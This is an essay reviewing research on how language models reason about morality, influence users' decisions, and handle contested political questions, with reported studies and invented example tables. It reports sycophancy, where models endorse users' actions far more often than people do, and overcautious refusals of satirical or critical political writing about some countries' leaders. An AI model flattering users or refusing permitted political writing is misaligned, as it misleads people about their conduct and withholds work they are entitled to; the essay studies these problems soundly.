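A model can match people's verdicts without understanding the reasons for them, so the benchmark MoReBench asks models to discuss moral dilemmas and scores their answers against lists of 10 to 30 criteria written by philosophers. Leading models did worse than many had expected. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) think the test was unfair because it compared the models' answers with lists of everything relevant, when the models had only been asked to answer. A sensible friend advising a daughter about her mother's pills, for example, wouldn't list 25 considerations.

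Zhu and Lazar also asked models to write lists of criteria like the philosophers'. The lists by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro covered 84% to 89% of what the philosophers had included, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' ordinary answers. The models' lists also contained many relevant points that the philosophers had missed. Of the philosophers' criteria, 44% broke the benchmark's rule against being too specific, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18 points on average.

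This convincingly explains much of the poor performance, but the new test may be too easy. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, covered 81% of the philosophers' points, compared with 54% in its ordinary answers. Either it has learned nearly as much about ethics as the leading models, or a long list of common moral concerns will match most of what a philosopher writes. Listing considerations is also easier than turning them into good advice. Zhu and Lazar say their results only partly support the view that models can recommend a reasonable action.

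*Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could reason correctly from norms they were given. Even the best models often failed to infer that whatever is obligatory is also permitted. But one inference the paper counts as valid goes from "You must take care of your health" to "You can choose to take care of your health". Rejecting this inference might be reasonable, since a duty seems to take the choice away.

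Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, distinguish between the ability to predict how a given population would judge a moral question and the ability to derive a judgment from a moral theory's principles and the relevant features of the case. Many tests do not separate these abilities, but a model can have either without the other. It might correctly predict that most people would give the mother her pills, yet be unable to give a valid argument for doing so, or it might argue validly from a theory that most people reject.

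More data can improve predictions about people, and philosophers can check what is derived from a moral theory, but somebody still has to choose the population or the theory. Developers seem to have made different choices, or at least their models behave differently. In a benchmark that The Decoder describes, Claude Opus 4.7 complied with only 24% of requests that would break a moral rule, such as a rule against lying, while xAI's Grok 4.2 carried out many requests that other models refused.

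## Do AI answers tell people what they ought to do?

The woman whose ninety-year-old mother wants to stop taking her blood pressure pills could get several kinds of answer from a chatbot. Here are four, with invented figures:

| What the model does | Answer | Goal the answer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| States an obligation | "She must keep taking them." | Preventing a stroke, however dizzy the pills make her |
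| Recommends | "I'd ask her doctor about a lower dose." | Keeping some protection while making her steadier on her feet |
| Ranks or selects | "Best first: a lower dose, a different pill, a reminder app." | Keeping her on some treatment |
| Describes | "Stopping would raise her chance of a stroke this year from 4% to 6%." | None, until the daughter adds one |

"She must keep taking them" is plainly a claim about what ought to be done, so the daughter knows she can dispute it. The list looks more like information, but its order depends on what counts as "best", and it leaves out the option of stopping the pills.

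The sentence about strokes is purely descriptive, and by Hume's law it doesn't entail that the mother ought to carry on. The daughter may well conclude this anyway, because she asked for help with a decision and will assume that the fact she got is the one that matters. If the model's answer had instead been that stopping would lower her mother's chance of a bad fall from 12% to 8%, she might have concluded the opposite, though both statements could be accurate. Weber saw this danger in speakers who let the facts speak for themselves.

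### How often models write "should"

In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart, Allred and colleagues (2026) measured the most explicit kind of normative language by counting "must", "should", "ought to", "need to", "has to", "have to" and "had to" in texts by people and by models. One collection had about 10 million words of narratives drawn from New York Times articles, and another had about 23 million words of answers to questions on subjects such as medicine and law. They also had GPT-4o write 150 stories and 150 school essays from prompts that people had already answered. The last collection was an existing set of replies by people and eleven models, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of these replies gave personal advice, and others responded to Reddit posts in which people asked whether they had behaved badly in a conflict.

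| Words of obligation per 10,000 words | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Narratives | 13.5 | 9.9 |
| Answers to questions | 29.2 | 21.8 |
| Stories | 25.7 | 7.6 |
| School essays | 52.9 | 25.3 |
| Personal advice (eleven models) | 47.9 | 13.0 to 23.1 |
| Reddit conflicts (eleven models) | 51.0 | 11.9 to 33.5 |

Most of the gap comes from everyday expressions. Averaged over the narratives and the answers to questions, people wrote "have to" 5.3 times per 10,000 words and models 1.7 times. People wrote "should" 6.1 times and models 4.6 times. Models wrote "must" slightly more often than people did, at 3.4 times to 2.5. Hart and colleagues think that models have picked up the habits of the formal prose in their training data. This doesn't explain everything, since GPT-4o hardly ever wrote "need to" in the essays, and that phrase is common in instructions. Preference training may also have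 made models' wording milder, and the study can't separate the two causes.

Counting words is a crude way to find normative claims. Of the four answers to the daughter, only "She must keep taking them" contains a word on the list. The count would miss the instruction "Ask her doctor about a lower dose" and would wrongly include "She must be tired," which isn't an instruction.

The gap also nearly disappears when counted per answer. In the set with eleven models, the models' replies averaged about 345 words and the people's about 124, so both contained roughly 0.6 of these words on average. The human figure would be lower if Hart and colleagues hadn't excluded replies of under 50 words, which were nearly half of the human ones. In the Reddit conflicts, other users had judged all of the posters to be in the wrong, so people had more occasion to write "you should have told her" than a model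 that took the poster's side.

Hart and colleagues didn't measure whether readers felt or acted differently. They cite an experiment by Kuang and Bicchieri in which telling people what they should do affected compliance more than a descriptive version of the same message. Answers with fewer "shoulds" might therefore have less influence, but someone would have to test that with models' answers.

### Do people follow a model's moral advice?

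An early experiment used the trolley problem, in which sacrificing one person saves several others. *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2023) found that ChatGPT's advice was inconsistent but influenced people's judgments even when they knew it came from a chatbot. People also underestimated how much it had influenced them. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and few people ever face such a choice.

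*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary dilemmas. In one, someone has agreed to sell a laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. GPT-4o wrote a selfish and an unselfish piece of advice for each of six dilemmas, and 189 people in Britain read one or the other. The researchers told some of them that the advice came from ChatGPT and others that it came from Frederick Shields, who had a PhD in philosophy. The selfish advice led to answers about 13 points more selfish on a 100-point scale than the unselfish advice did. The supposed source made no significant difference to the advice's effect, although people rated the philosopher as more reliable.

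In a second study, 490 people gave their opinion on a dilemma and then chatted with a model that the researchers had set up to be either helpful or useless. When someone asked about lazy teammates on a group project, the useless version suggested daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated its advice at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50, compared with 38 for the helpful version. Both versions then gave the same sensible-looking advice on the original dilemma, and people changed their answers by about the same amount whichever version they had used, with an average change of 18.5 points out of 100. Some of that change could have come from people reconsidering on their own, because no group answered twice without getting advice in between.

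In a third study, the model gave good reasons, absurd reasons or no reasons for its recommendation. Good reasons were no more persuasive than none, and absurd ones may have been less persuasive. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to any advice that seems good enough. *Justification optional*, a later experiment by Krügel's team with 1,269 people, also found that people accepted advice just as readily without reasons. This was equally true when they thought the advice came from a human moral advisor.

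Deference isn't the only possible explanation, because a person who reads only "sell it to your uncle" already knows about the promise and can supply the reason himself. The evidence also conflicts. *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) found that an AI system's recommendations influenced moral judgments about as much as pressure from other people when the recommendations came with reasons, but less when they didn't.

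### Ratings and behaviour

People often rate models' moral advice highly. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025), 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. They rated GPT-4o's advice as more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that nuance was the only quality on which the two didn't differ significantly. Knowledge at Wharton describes a blind comparison based on the same column, where ordinary participants preferred ChatGPT's advice 59.6% of the time, but ethics professors and clergy couldn't tell which was more useful.

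These ratings are facts about the raters, and they may depend more on writing style than on ethics. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* makes this criticism of an earlier study that compared ChatGPT with undergraduates. Ratings also depend on which human the model is compared with. Landes and colleagues' participants trusted a philosopher more than ChatGPT when both gave the same unselfish advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, found the reverse, by a large margin (0.92 standard deviations), but their human advisors were other participants in an online study, who wrote about 65 words per conversation compared with the model's 525.

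Maier and colleagues also entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity if they won. People who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 said they would give £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another person and £30.40 for those who got no advice. None of the differences was statistically significant. However, the evidence that ChatGPT had no effect is weak, because the results were only about 2.4 times as likely if it had no effect as under the alternative the researchers tested.

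When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to divide the prize, it gave the whole £97 to charity in all 20 attempts. In conversations where it suggested a donation, the average was £36.70, almost the same as the human advisors' £35.90. The researchers think the model accommodated each person's point of view, which may also be why it had so little effect. Landes and colleagues, by contrast, had their model argue for one side.

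Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger trial of everyday personal advice, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI*. They had 2,302 people in Britain talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the model's advice, as did 59.5% of the control group. The 16-point difference is a better measure of what the advice sessions added than the 75.6% figure. People were more likely to say they had followed advice after discussing their health (73%) than their careers (65%), and more than 60% said they had followed even high-stakes advice. Those who had discussed personal issues ended up with no better well-being than the control group.

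### Taking the user's side

A model can also influence someone by approving of what she has already done. Researchers call a model *sycophantic* when it flatters people or agrees with them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared replies from eleven models with replies from people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

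They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a model that did one or the other. After approval, people in the live chats rated themselves about 1 point more "in the right" on a 7-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects in the imagined conflicts were larger, at 1.6 to 2.1 points for being in the right and 1.0 to 1.3 points for willingness to repair. People also wrote messages to the other person, and 50% apologised or admitted fault after approval, compared with 75% after disapproval.

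These experiments compared an approving model with a disapproving one, so they can't show how much of the difference came from the flattery and how much from the criticism. Cheng and colleagues included no neutral condition, partly because people often read "neutral" replies as approval. For example, if the daughter asks how to get a stubborn old woman to swallow her pills, a reply that suggests crushing them into yoghurt implies that the mother's refusal doesn't count, even if it never uses the word "should".

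People who considered the advisor more objective were more affected by its approval, and participants often described the flattering models as "fair" or "honest". A biased answer can therefore be more persuasive when it appears neutral. Preference training may encourage such answers, because participants rated the approving replies as better and were more willing to use the model again.

Maier and colleagues point out that Cheng's comparison relied heavily on Reddit, where people like to argue. In their own donation chats, which used ordinary participants as the human advisors, the model still affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. So models seem more agreeable than people, though endorsing a plan to keep most of a lottery prize is less worrying than endorsing a lie.

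### Can something that asserts nothing give advice?

One view is that a language model can't really advise anyone, because it asserts nothing. A friend who says "talk to her doctor" takes responsibility for the suggestion, and the daughter can blame the friend if it was careless. A model only produces likely words. Landes and colleagues accept much of this. They hold that deferring to a model's advice is especially inappropriate because the advice doesn't come from any commitment to truth or other values. But they think readers can still learn from the reasons in the text, just as they can learn from a good argument by someone they distrust.

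The opposing view is that AI answers carry weight because people rely on them and because they reach so many people, regardless of what kind of system gives them. Cheng and colleagues found that flattering replies affected people just as much when they thought an AI system had written them as when they thought a human had, even though they trusted the AI less. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* points out that people send ChatGPT about a billion messages a day, so any moral leaning it had could affect a whole society. A model that is too quick to tell people to leave their partners could do more damage than a friend with the same habit, because it may give that advice to millions.

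Both sides can be right, because a model's answers can change what people do whether or not the daughter has good reason to take its word. The experiments show that a model can influence people without asserting anything. But that influence doesn't give it authority, since a false rumour can also reach millions of people.

The argument from assertion also has a weakness. A thermometer asserts nothing, yet a nurse is right to rely on it because people have tested it against other thermometers. Nobody has an equally good test for moral advice, since high ratings only show that people like it. The lack of such a test seems a better reason for the daughter to weigh the model's advice herself, and it applies to human advisors too. Landes and colleagues note that many philosophers find it odd to believe that eating meat is wrong solely because a friend or a priest says so, partly because someone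 who does this never understands why it is wrong.

### What disclaimers change

Developers often add a notice that the model can make mistakes. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested such a notice on 400 people, who answered hard logic questions and estimated the number of beans in a jar, both before and after seeing advice from GPT-4o. The researchers made sure that about half of the advice was bad. On the logic questions, people were 1.17 times as likely to follow good advice as bad advice without the notice, and 1.62 times as likely with it. The notice did not significantly change this ratio for the bean estimates.

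The review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites this experiment as the most direct evidence that warnings change awareness more readily than behaviour. That claim fits the bean-jar task better than the logic questions, where the notice did change people's behaviour.

In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) had 52 people rate short paragraphs, some with notices such as "This is general information, not medical advice". Neither the notice's position nor bold type made a significant difference to how much people said the notice had influenced them. But people who saw no notice still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, barely below the 3.40 for a notice in bold, so the question can't have measured much.

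Such notices probably wouldn't help much with moral advice. A person can recheck the answer to a logic question, but she has no similar way to check advice about a quarrel with her sister. Luettgau and colleagues told everyone in their trial to treat the model's advice with caution, and most people still reported following it. Because every participant got the warning, the trial can't show whether it helped. A warning that the answer may be inaccurate also wouldn't address the problem with the stroke figure, which may be accurate. The daughter also needs the figure for falls, and she needs to ask her mother whether she is more afraid of a stroke or a fall.

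## Can a chatbot be neutral on contested political and moral questions?

The daughter can ask her mother what she fears most, because the decision mainly concerns one person. When someone asks a chatbot whether meat should be taxed, the people affected disagree, and many on both sides may use the same chatbot. People often want it to be neutral on such questions. They may mean that it should have no values or that it should treat opposing sides alike, which are different requirements. A faulty voting machine has no values, but it can still lose more of one party's votes. A debate moderator may have strong opinions about meat and still give each speaker five minutes, because she values giving both sides a hearing.

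### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argues that no chatbot can fully achieve it. Neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility, so people who reject those values will already be dissatisfied with it. The middle ground between left and right is also a political position, as Weber warned. Saying nothing helps whichever side is already stronger. In a country without a meat tax, for example, silence helps the people who don't want one. Nobody can fully check whether an answer was neutral, because its consequences are uncertain and the intentions of the chatbot's makers are hidden.

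Neutrality is also difficult for technical reasons. The people who write the training texts and rate the answers have political leanings, which the model can pick up. The model's word choice is partly random, so it could be balanced on average and still give a particular user a one-sided answer.

The argument from tolerance shows that neutrality isn't free of values, but the moderator's kind of neutrality doesn't have to be. Fisher and colleagues accept that a neutrality openly based on tolerance may be possible. The argument from silence is about effects, and a moderator can treat two speakers alike even if the more famous one gains more from the debate. An answer can also be neutral even if its neutrality is hard to check. Together, these arguments make a convincing case that a chatbot can't leave every side exactly as strong as before, but a weaker case against a chatbot that only tries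 to treat the sides fairly.

Fisher and colleagues want developers to keep trying to make chatbots neutral. They cite the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A referee who favours the home team once is more neutral than one who does so throughout the match. Developers can therefore aim for approximate neutrality, though they need a way to tell which of two chatbots is closer to neutral.

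### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations. Four apply to a single output, three to a whole system, and one to the "ecosystem" of all the AI models people use. Here is how each might deal with a question about the meat tax:

| Level | Approximation | What happens | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | Refusal | The chatbot declines to answer. | The user learns nothing. |
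| Output | Avoidance | It explains what a meat tax is. | The user may be frustrated, and a fact about current policy can sound like approval of it. |
| Output | Reasonable pluralism | It gives every reasonable view. | Someone must decide which views are reasonable, and the answer gets long. |
| Output | Output transparency | It takes a side and labels the answer as slanted. | The answer may still persuade people unduly. |
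| System | Uniform neutrality | It answers everyone in the same way, and treats similar topics alike. | It can't adapt to the user, and may be slanted in the same way for everyone. |
| System | Reflective neutrality | It mirrors each user's own leaning. | Users hear fewer opposing views. |
| System | System transparency | Its developer publishes the model's known slants. | The slants remain. |
| Ecosystem | Neutrality through diversity | Users choose among chatbots with different leanings. | Users may get contradictory answers, and some of the chatbots may spread falsehoods. |

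No chatbot could adopt all eight standards, because some of them conflict. Under uniform neutrality, a vegan and a cattle farmer get the same answer about the tax, while under reflective neutrality they get different ones. Moving a chatbot closer to one of these standards moves it further from the other, so Raz's point about degrees doesn't settle which chatbot is more neutral. A chatbot that refuses to argue for the tax but agrees to argue against it is also biased, even though each refusal looks cautious on its own.

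Fisher and colleagues also tested several models, after deciding which approximation of neutrality suited each kind of question. They thought questions about universal rights needed no approximation and that models should answer them directly. They wrote 48 such questions based on the United Nations' declaration of human rights. GPT-4o gave direct answers to 65% of them, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views on 69% and avoided another 17%. These models are old now, and GPT-4o classified all the answers, including its own. But the scoring illustrates a lasting difficulty, which is that people disagree about which rights are universal. The declaration includes a right to paid holidays, for example, which some people don't consider a right. To them, Claude's caution would look more neutral than GPT-4o's directness.

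### Maximum equal approval

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) explains why it would be a mistake to require that a chatbot never change anyone's political opinions. In an experiment Stray describes from early 2024, talking about politics with several language models made people more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. A developer could train a model to have no such effect by penalising it whenever people's voting intentions moved. But people sometimes have good reasons to change their minds, and the model would learn to withhold those reasons, perhaps by lying. Stray therefore doesn't count the shift towards Biden as proof of bias, because it may have been legitimate if good arguments caused it.

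Stray proposes a different standard, *maximum equal approval*. Under this standard, a chatbot answering a question on a controversial topic should give the answer that the same percentage of people on each side would approve of, with that percentage as high as possible. People approve of an answer if they think it fairly includes their perspective. Stray compares this to Wikipedia's neutral point of view policy. Unlike most definitions of neutrality, his includes a way to measure it, which is to show people an answer and ask whether it is fair.

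Suppose they show three answers about the meat tax to supporters and opponents, with these invented results:

| Answer | Supporters who find it fair | Opponents who find it fair |
|---|---|---|
| A: argues for the tax, then briefly mentions its cost to poor families | 85% | 40% |
| B: gives each side's main reasons at similar length | 62% | 62% |
| C: calls the question complicated and stops | 45% | 45% |

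Answer B best meets Stray's standard. Answer A has the highest average, 62.5%, but that is because supporters like it. Answer C is equally acceptable to both sides, but not very acceptable to either.

Now suppose someone improves B, so that 70% of supporters and 64% of opponents find it fair. If approval had to be exactly equal, the old version would win, even though more people on both sides find the new one fair. Stray also describes the standard as the highest approval that all sides can reach simultaneously. On that reading the new version wins, because at least 64% of each side finds it fair. This seems the better reading, and surveys could rarely establish exact equality. With 100 people on each side, a gap of six points could easily be chance.

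### When one side is wrong

The meat tax is largely a dispute about what matters. Stray's standard is harder to apply when one side has its facts wrong. Suppose a user asks whether childhood vaccines cause autism, and researchers survey people who think they don't and people who think they do. These figures are also invented:

| Answer | "They don't" | "They do" | Approval both sides reach |
|---|---|---|---|
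| "Large studies have found no link." | 95% | 15% | 15% |
| "The experts are divided." | 30% | 75% | 30% |
| "Large studies have found no link. Parents may suspect one because signs of autism often appear around the age of vaccination." | 70% | 25% | 25% |

The standard selects the second answer, which is false. If 35% of the people who blame vaccines had found the third answer fair, the standard would have selected that one instead. So whether the chatbot tells the truth depends on how willing the mistaken side is to call a true answer fair. A group could exploit this by calling every answer unfair except the one it wants.

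The obvious fix is to discard false answers before the survey, which leaves the third answer as the winner. This fits Stray's view that better facts *should* persuade people, and he offers his standard only as a default "in the absence of more specific knowledge". But someone has to judge the facts first, and the losing side may call that judgment political.

Accuracy can't justify every exception to this standard. Few people would want a chatbot to answer whether women should be allowed to vote in a way that opponents find as fair as everyone else does. But no study could show that the opponents have made a factual mistake. A developer who leaves them out of the survey is making a moral judgment that the question is closed. I think that judgment is right, but it doesn't follow from the standard itself.

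Neutrality is also difficult on religious questions. A chatbot can say "Muslims believe that the Quran is the word of God", which is accurate and doesn't take a side on whether the belief is true. A Muslim might still object that the same chatbot says "the Earth is round" without adding "geographers believe". Religious questions also have many more than two sides. Christians, Hindus and atheists would all have to find the answer fair too, and the lowest approval among the groups can only stay the same or fall as more groups are included.

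### Six models and a Swedish election

Researchers have mostly measured political slant in simpler ways. One of the largest tests took place before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) tested six models on 107 political proposals, such as "A meat tax should be introduced", each combined with 77 writing tasks, including speeches, policy briefs and social media captions. Each combination came in three versions: one neutral, one calling the proposal a good idea and one calling it a bad idea. That made 24,717 prompts per model and 148,302 in total, of which 146,350 produced usable text.

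Another model then classified each text as purely for the proposal, mostly for, balanced, mostly against or purely against, or as a refusal. The team scored these positions from +2 to −2, leaving out refusals, and averaged them. For example, xAI's Grok 4.3 wrote 74 texts from the neutral prompts about introducing a third legal gender. Of these, 11 were purely for it, 1 was mostly for it, 25 were balanced, 17 were mostly against and 20 were purely against. Its score was therefore

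(2 × 11 + 1 − 17 − 2 × 20) / 74 ≈ −0.46.

The other five models averaged +0.83. Grok was also more conservative than them on several questions about migration and crime. Its answers favored requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants (+1.22), while the other models averaged about zero.

The team could compare the models with Sweden's eight parliamentary parties on 97 of the proposals, using party positions from popular online voting guides. The Social Democrats, the main centre-left party, were closest to all six models, at an average distance of 1.45 to 1.52 points, though for Grok they practically tied with the conservative Moderates. But none of the differences between parties was statistically significant once the team allowed for the number of comparisons. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*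 (2026), Bruinsma says one can't conclude that the models support any party.

The distances are also hard to interpret, because the voting guides gave parties no neutral option. A party could only agree or disagree (+1 or −1), or do so completely (+2 or −2). A model that wrote balanced texts on every issue would score 0 on each, putting it 1 point away from a party that always answered mildly and 2 points from one that always answered "completely". So a model may be close to a party because they share opinions, or only because the party's answers were mild. The study is good evidence that the models don't strongly prefer one party, but weaker evidence that they are politically centrist.

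### How the task changes the result

In June 2026 The Washington Post put political questions to six chatbots and recorded whether each answer contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the results. Five of the developers also appear in the Swedish study, so one can compare the two tests:

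| Developer's model | US questions: answers with only left-leaning arguments | Swedish tasks: issues with mostly balanced texts | Swedish tasks: issues with mostly one-sided support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 80% | 77 of 107 | 2 of 107 |
| DeepSeek | 70% | 11 of 107 | 38 of 107 |
| Claude | 43% | 31 of 107 | 21 of 107 |
| Grok | 40% | 9 of 107 | 50 of 107 |
| Gemini | 7% | 43 of 107 | 27 of 107 |

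GPT was the most one-sided model in the American test and the most balanced in the Swedish one. Different model versions may explain part of this difference. The Post tested GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the Swedish team used a model labelled "GPT Chat Latest", Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. But both tests included DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.3, and those two also changed places in the ranking.

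The tasks explain part of the difference. The Post asked questions, so any one-sidedness in the answers came from the chatbot. Bruinsma and colleagues asked for pieces of writing, and even their neutral prompts could invite support. One example is "Write an argumentative essay on why Sweden should adopt the Euro". A model that responds with an essay in favour of the euro is following the instruction. This may be why no model mostly opposed any proposal. It may also be why the five models other than Grok scored +0.79 on average for repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, although they also supported a third legal gender. Those positions point in opposite political directions, but in both cases the models supported the proposal in the prompt.

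Other researchers test models by making them choose a position. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study in which researchers asked models to take positions on statements from Danish candidate tests and concluded that people shouldn't use chatbots for political advice. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* used political quizzes on seven chatbots and found that all except Grok had changed little in response to politics in Washington. Quizzes make models easy to compare, but they can reveal a leaning that a user who asks for an explanation would never see, or miss one that appears only when the model writes a speech.

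Developers can test their own models with pairs of opposite requests, such as an essay for a wealth tax and an essay against it, and check whether the model does both equally well. In the Swedish study, which used similar positive and negative prompts, GPT wrote in favour of a proposal 83% of the time when the prompt called it a good idea, and against it 98% of the time when the prompt called it a bad idea. That gap isn't a left-wing or right-wing bias, because the list contained proposals of both kinds. A test of political bias would have to sort the requests by side first. Even a model that passed that test perfectly could still give left-leaning answers to people who don't request a side.

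### Where is the middle?

Testers must also choose a reference point for measuring political slant. Bruinsma and colleagues note that in a similar test in the United States, every model was closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans. They suggest that Sweden is generally further left than the United States, for instance on taxes and welfare. If so, the same answer about public health care could be moderate in Sweden but left-wing in the United States.

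One option is to treat the national majority's view as neutral. The Decoder points out that GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades. But majorities change, and a chatbot that followed them would be popular rather than even-handed. The Post's method instead rewards any answer that gives both sides. When Post reporters asked whether the United States should use its military to conquer new territory, only Gemini offered an argument in favour. Counting this as balance assumes that conquest has two respectable sides. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in the test conflict with scientific consensus or human rights, so demanding balance would treat facts or basic rights as matters of opinion. This objection is fair for those topics, but it doesn't explain one-sided answers about taxing the wealthy.

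A third approach is to let users judge. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025), in *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models*, had 10,007 Americans compare pairs of answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as left-leaning. The Democrats' agreement counts against the idea that Republicans were merely objecting to facts they disliked, especially since most of the topics involved trade-offs between values. When the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance, the answers became more ambivalent and people saw them as more neutral. Republicans also became slightly more interested in using the models. A developer can thus reduce perceived slant without retraining the model, though Westwood and colleagues warn that perception is only one of several criteria.

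Using a model as the judge avoids the expense of a survey, but the results then depend on where the model places the political centre. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) had models classify news articles. The models often labelled neutral articles as left-leaning, and they recognised 19% of "far left" content but only 2% of "far right" content. The Swedish team partly avoided this problem by having its classifier judge only whether a text supported the proposal, but the team had not finished checking those classifications against human ones when it published.

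### Criticism of kings and presidents

Treating governments even-handedly raises different questions from treating parties even-handedly. In March 2026 the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten models on five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). Its researchers sent seven prompts about four leaders or institutions in each place, five times each, and got 13,524 responses. According to the Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), the models refused 34% of requests for a critical protest flyer or a satirical limerick about the places that enforce such laws, and 14% of those about the places that don't.

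The researchers wrote in English from an Australian internet address, so the law where the user appeared to be doesn't explain the refusals. Gemini 3 Pro's refusal to make a flyer about the king cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy. Some models' refusals cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then made flyers about Donald Trump and King Charles. The Board warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable, and it couldn't establish why the models refused. Developers may have added the restrictions deliberately, or the models may have learned them from their training texts.

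One defense of the difference is that a flyer against the Thai king can put a protester in prison. The models' advice against joining protests often included warnings about such risks. This risk is a reason to warn the user, but a poor reason to refuse to write a limerick for someone in Brisbane, who is unlikely to face it.

The Board bases its criticism on international human rights law, which protects political speech and condemns governments that punish it. That standard is not quite uniform neutrality, which would require the models to treat all ten places alike. The models were also more likely to tell users to support the permissive governments, often citing democratic values. This is unequal treatment, but someone who accepts the Board's human rights standard could welcome it.

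A chatbot's answer can also depend on the language of the question. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study, published in *Nature* in May 2026, in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether China is a democracy. In English it answered that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that it depends on how you define democracy. The researchers found no evidence that governments had deliberately tried to influence chatbots. Training on texts from places with heavy censorship could produce the difference without anyone intending it.

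### The American rule on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that made neutrality a condition for selling language models to the American government. The order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), sets out two principles. The first is that models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty. The second is that they must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that don't manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI", meaning diversity, equity and inclusion. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

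The case for the order is that the government serves people of every political view and shouldn't buy tools that work against some of them. The order gives examples of models that put ideology before accuracy, including one that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders in its pictures. It applies only to what the government buys, and it says officials should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. Someone who rejects Trump's politics could still accept this much. A tax office that uses a chatbot to answer the public shouldn't use one that lectures people about race or immigration.

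Critics object that the order itself takes a side, because it treats one position on DEI as bias and the other as the neutral starting point. DEI is the only dogma the order names, and it belongs to the president's opponents. The Congressional Black Caucus Foundation's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025) quotes the chair of a congressional caucus on DEI, who traces DEI's principles to the "unfinished promises of our Constitution". The order's definition of DEI also includes the "incorporation of concepts like" unconscious bias and systemic racism. Whether employers treat equally qualified applicants differently because of race is partly a factual question. A model that reported evidence that they do would satisfy the principle of truthfulness, but an official might think it had incorporated a forbidden concept.

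In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall also criticizes the administration because it had not yet defined ideological bias, said how to measure it, or given guidance on keeping the rule from turning into censorship. Without a way to measure bias, a company that wants a contract may guess what officials would like to read.

The guidance on applying the order, issued in December 2025, is milder. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), by the director of the White House budget office, repeats the ban on "ideological dogmas" but omits "such as DEI". It requires agencies to request a model's acceptable use policy, a summary of its training and tests, user guides and a way to report biased answers. Agencies may also ask for the instructions the developer places ahead of users' messages and the results of bias tests, such as those using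 pairs of prompts on political topics. They had until 11 March 2026 to change their purchasing rules, and the guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it. It isn't binding for national security systems.

Much of this is closer to system transparency than to neutrality. The order lets companies meet the second principle by disclosing their models' ideological judgments, so a developer could in theory keep a value by stating it openly. That weakens the objection that the rule dictates what models may say, though how much depends on the contracts. Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, drafted a clause that again called DEI an "ideological dogma". Under that draft, officials could suspend a system until they were satisfied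 that it complied, and a company that lost its contract might have to pay for the system's removal.

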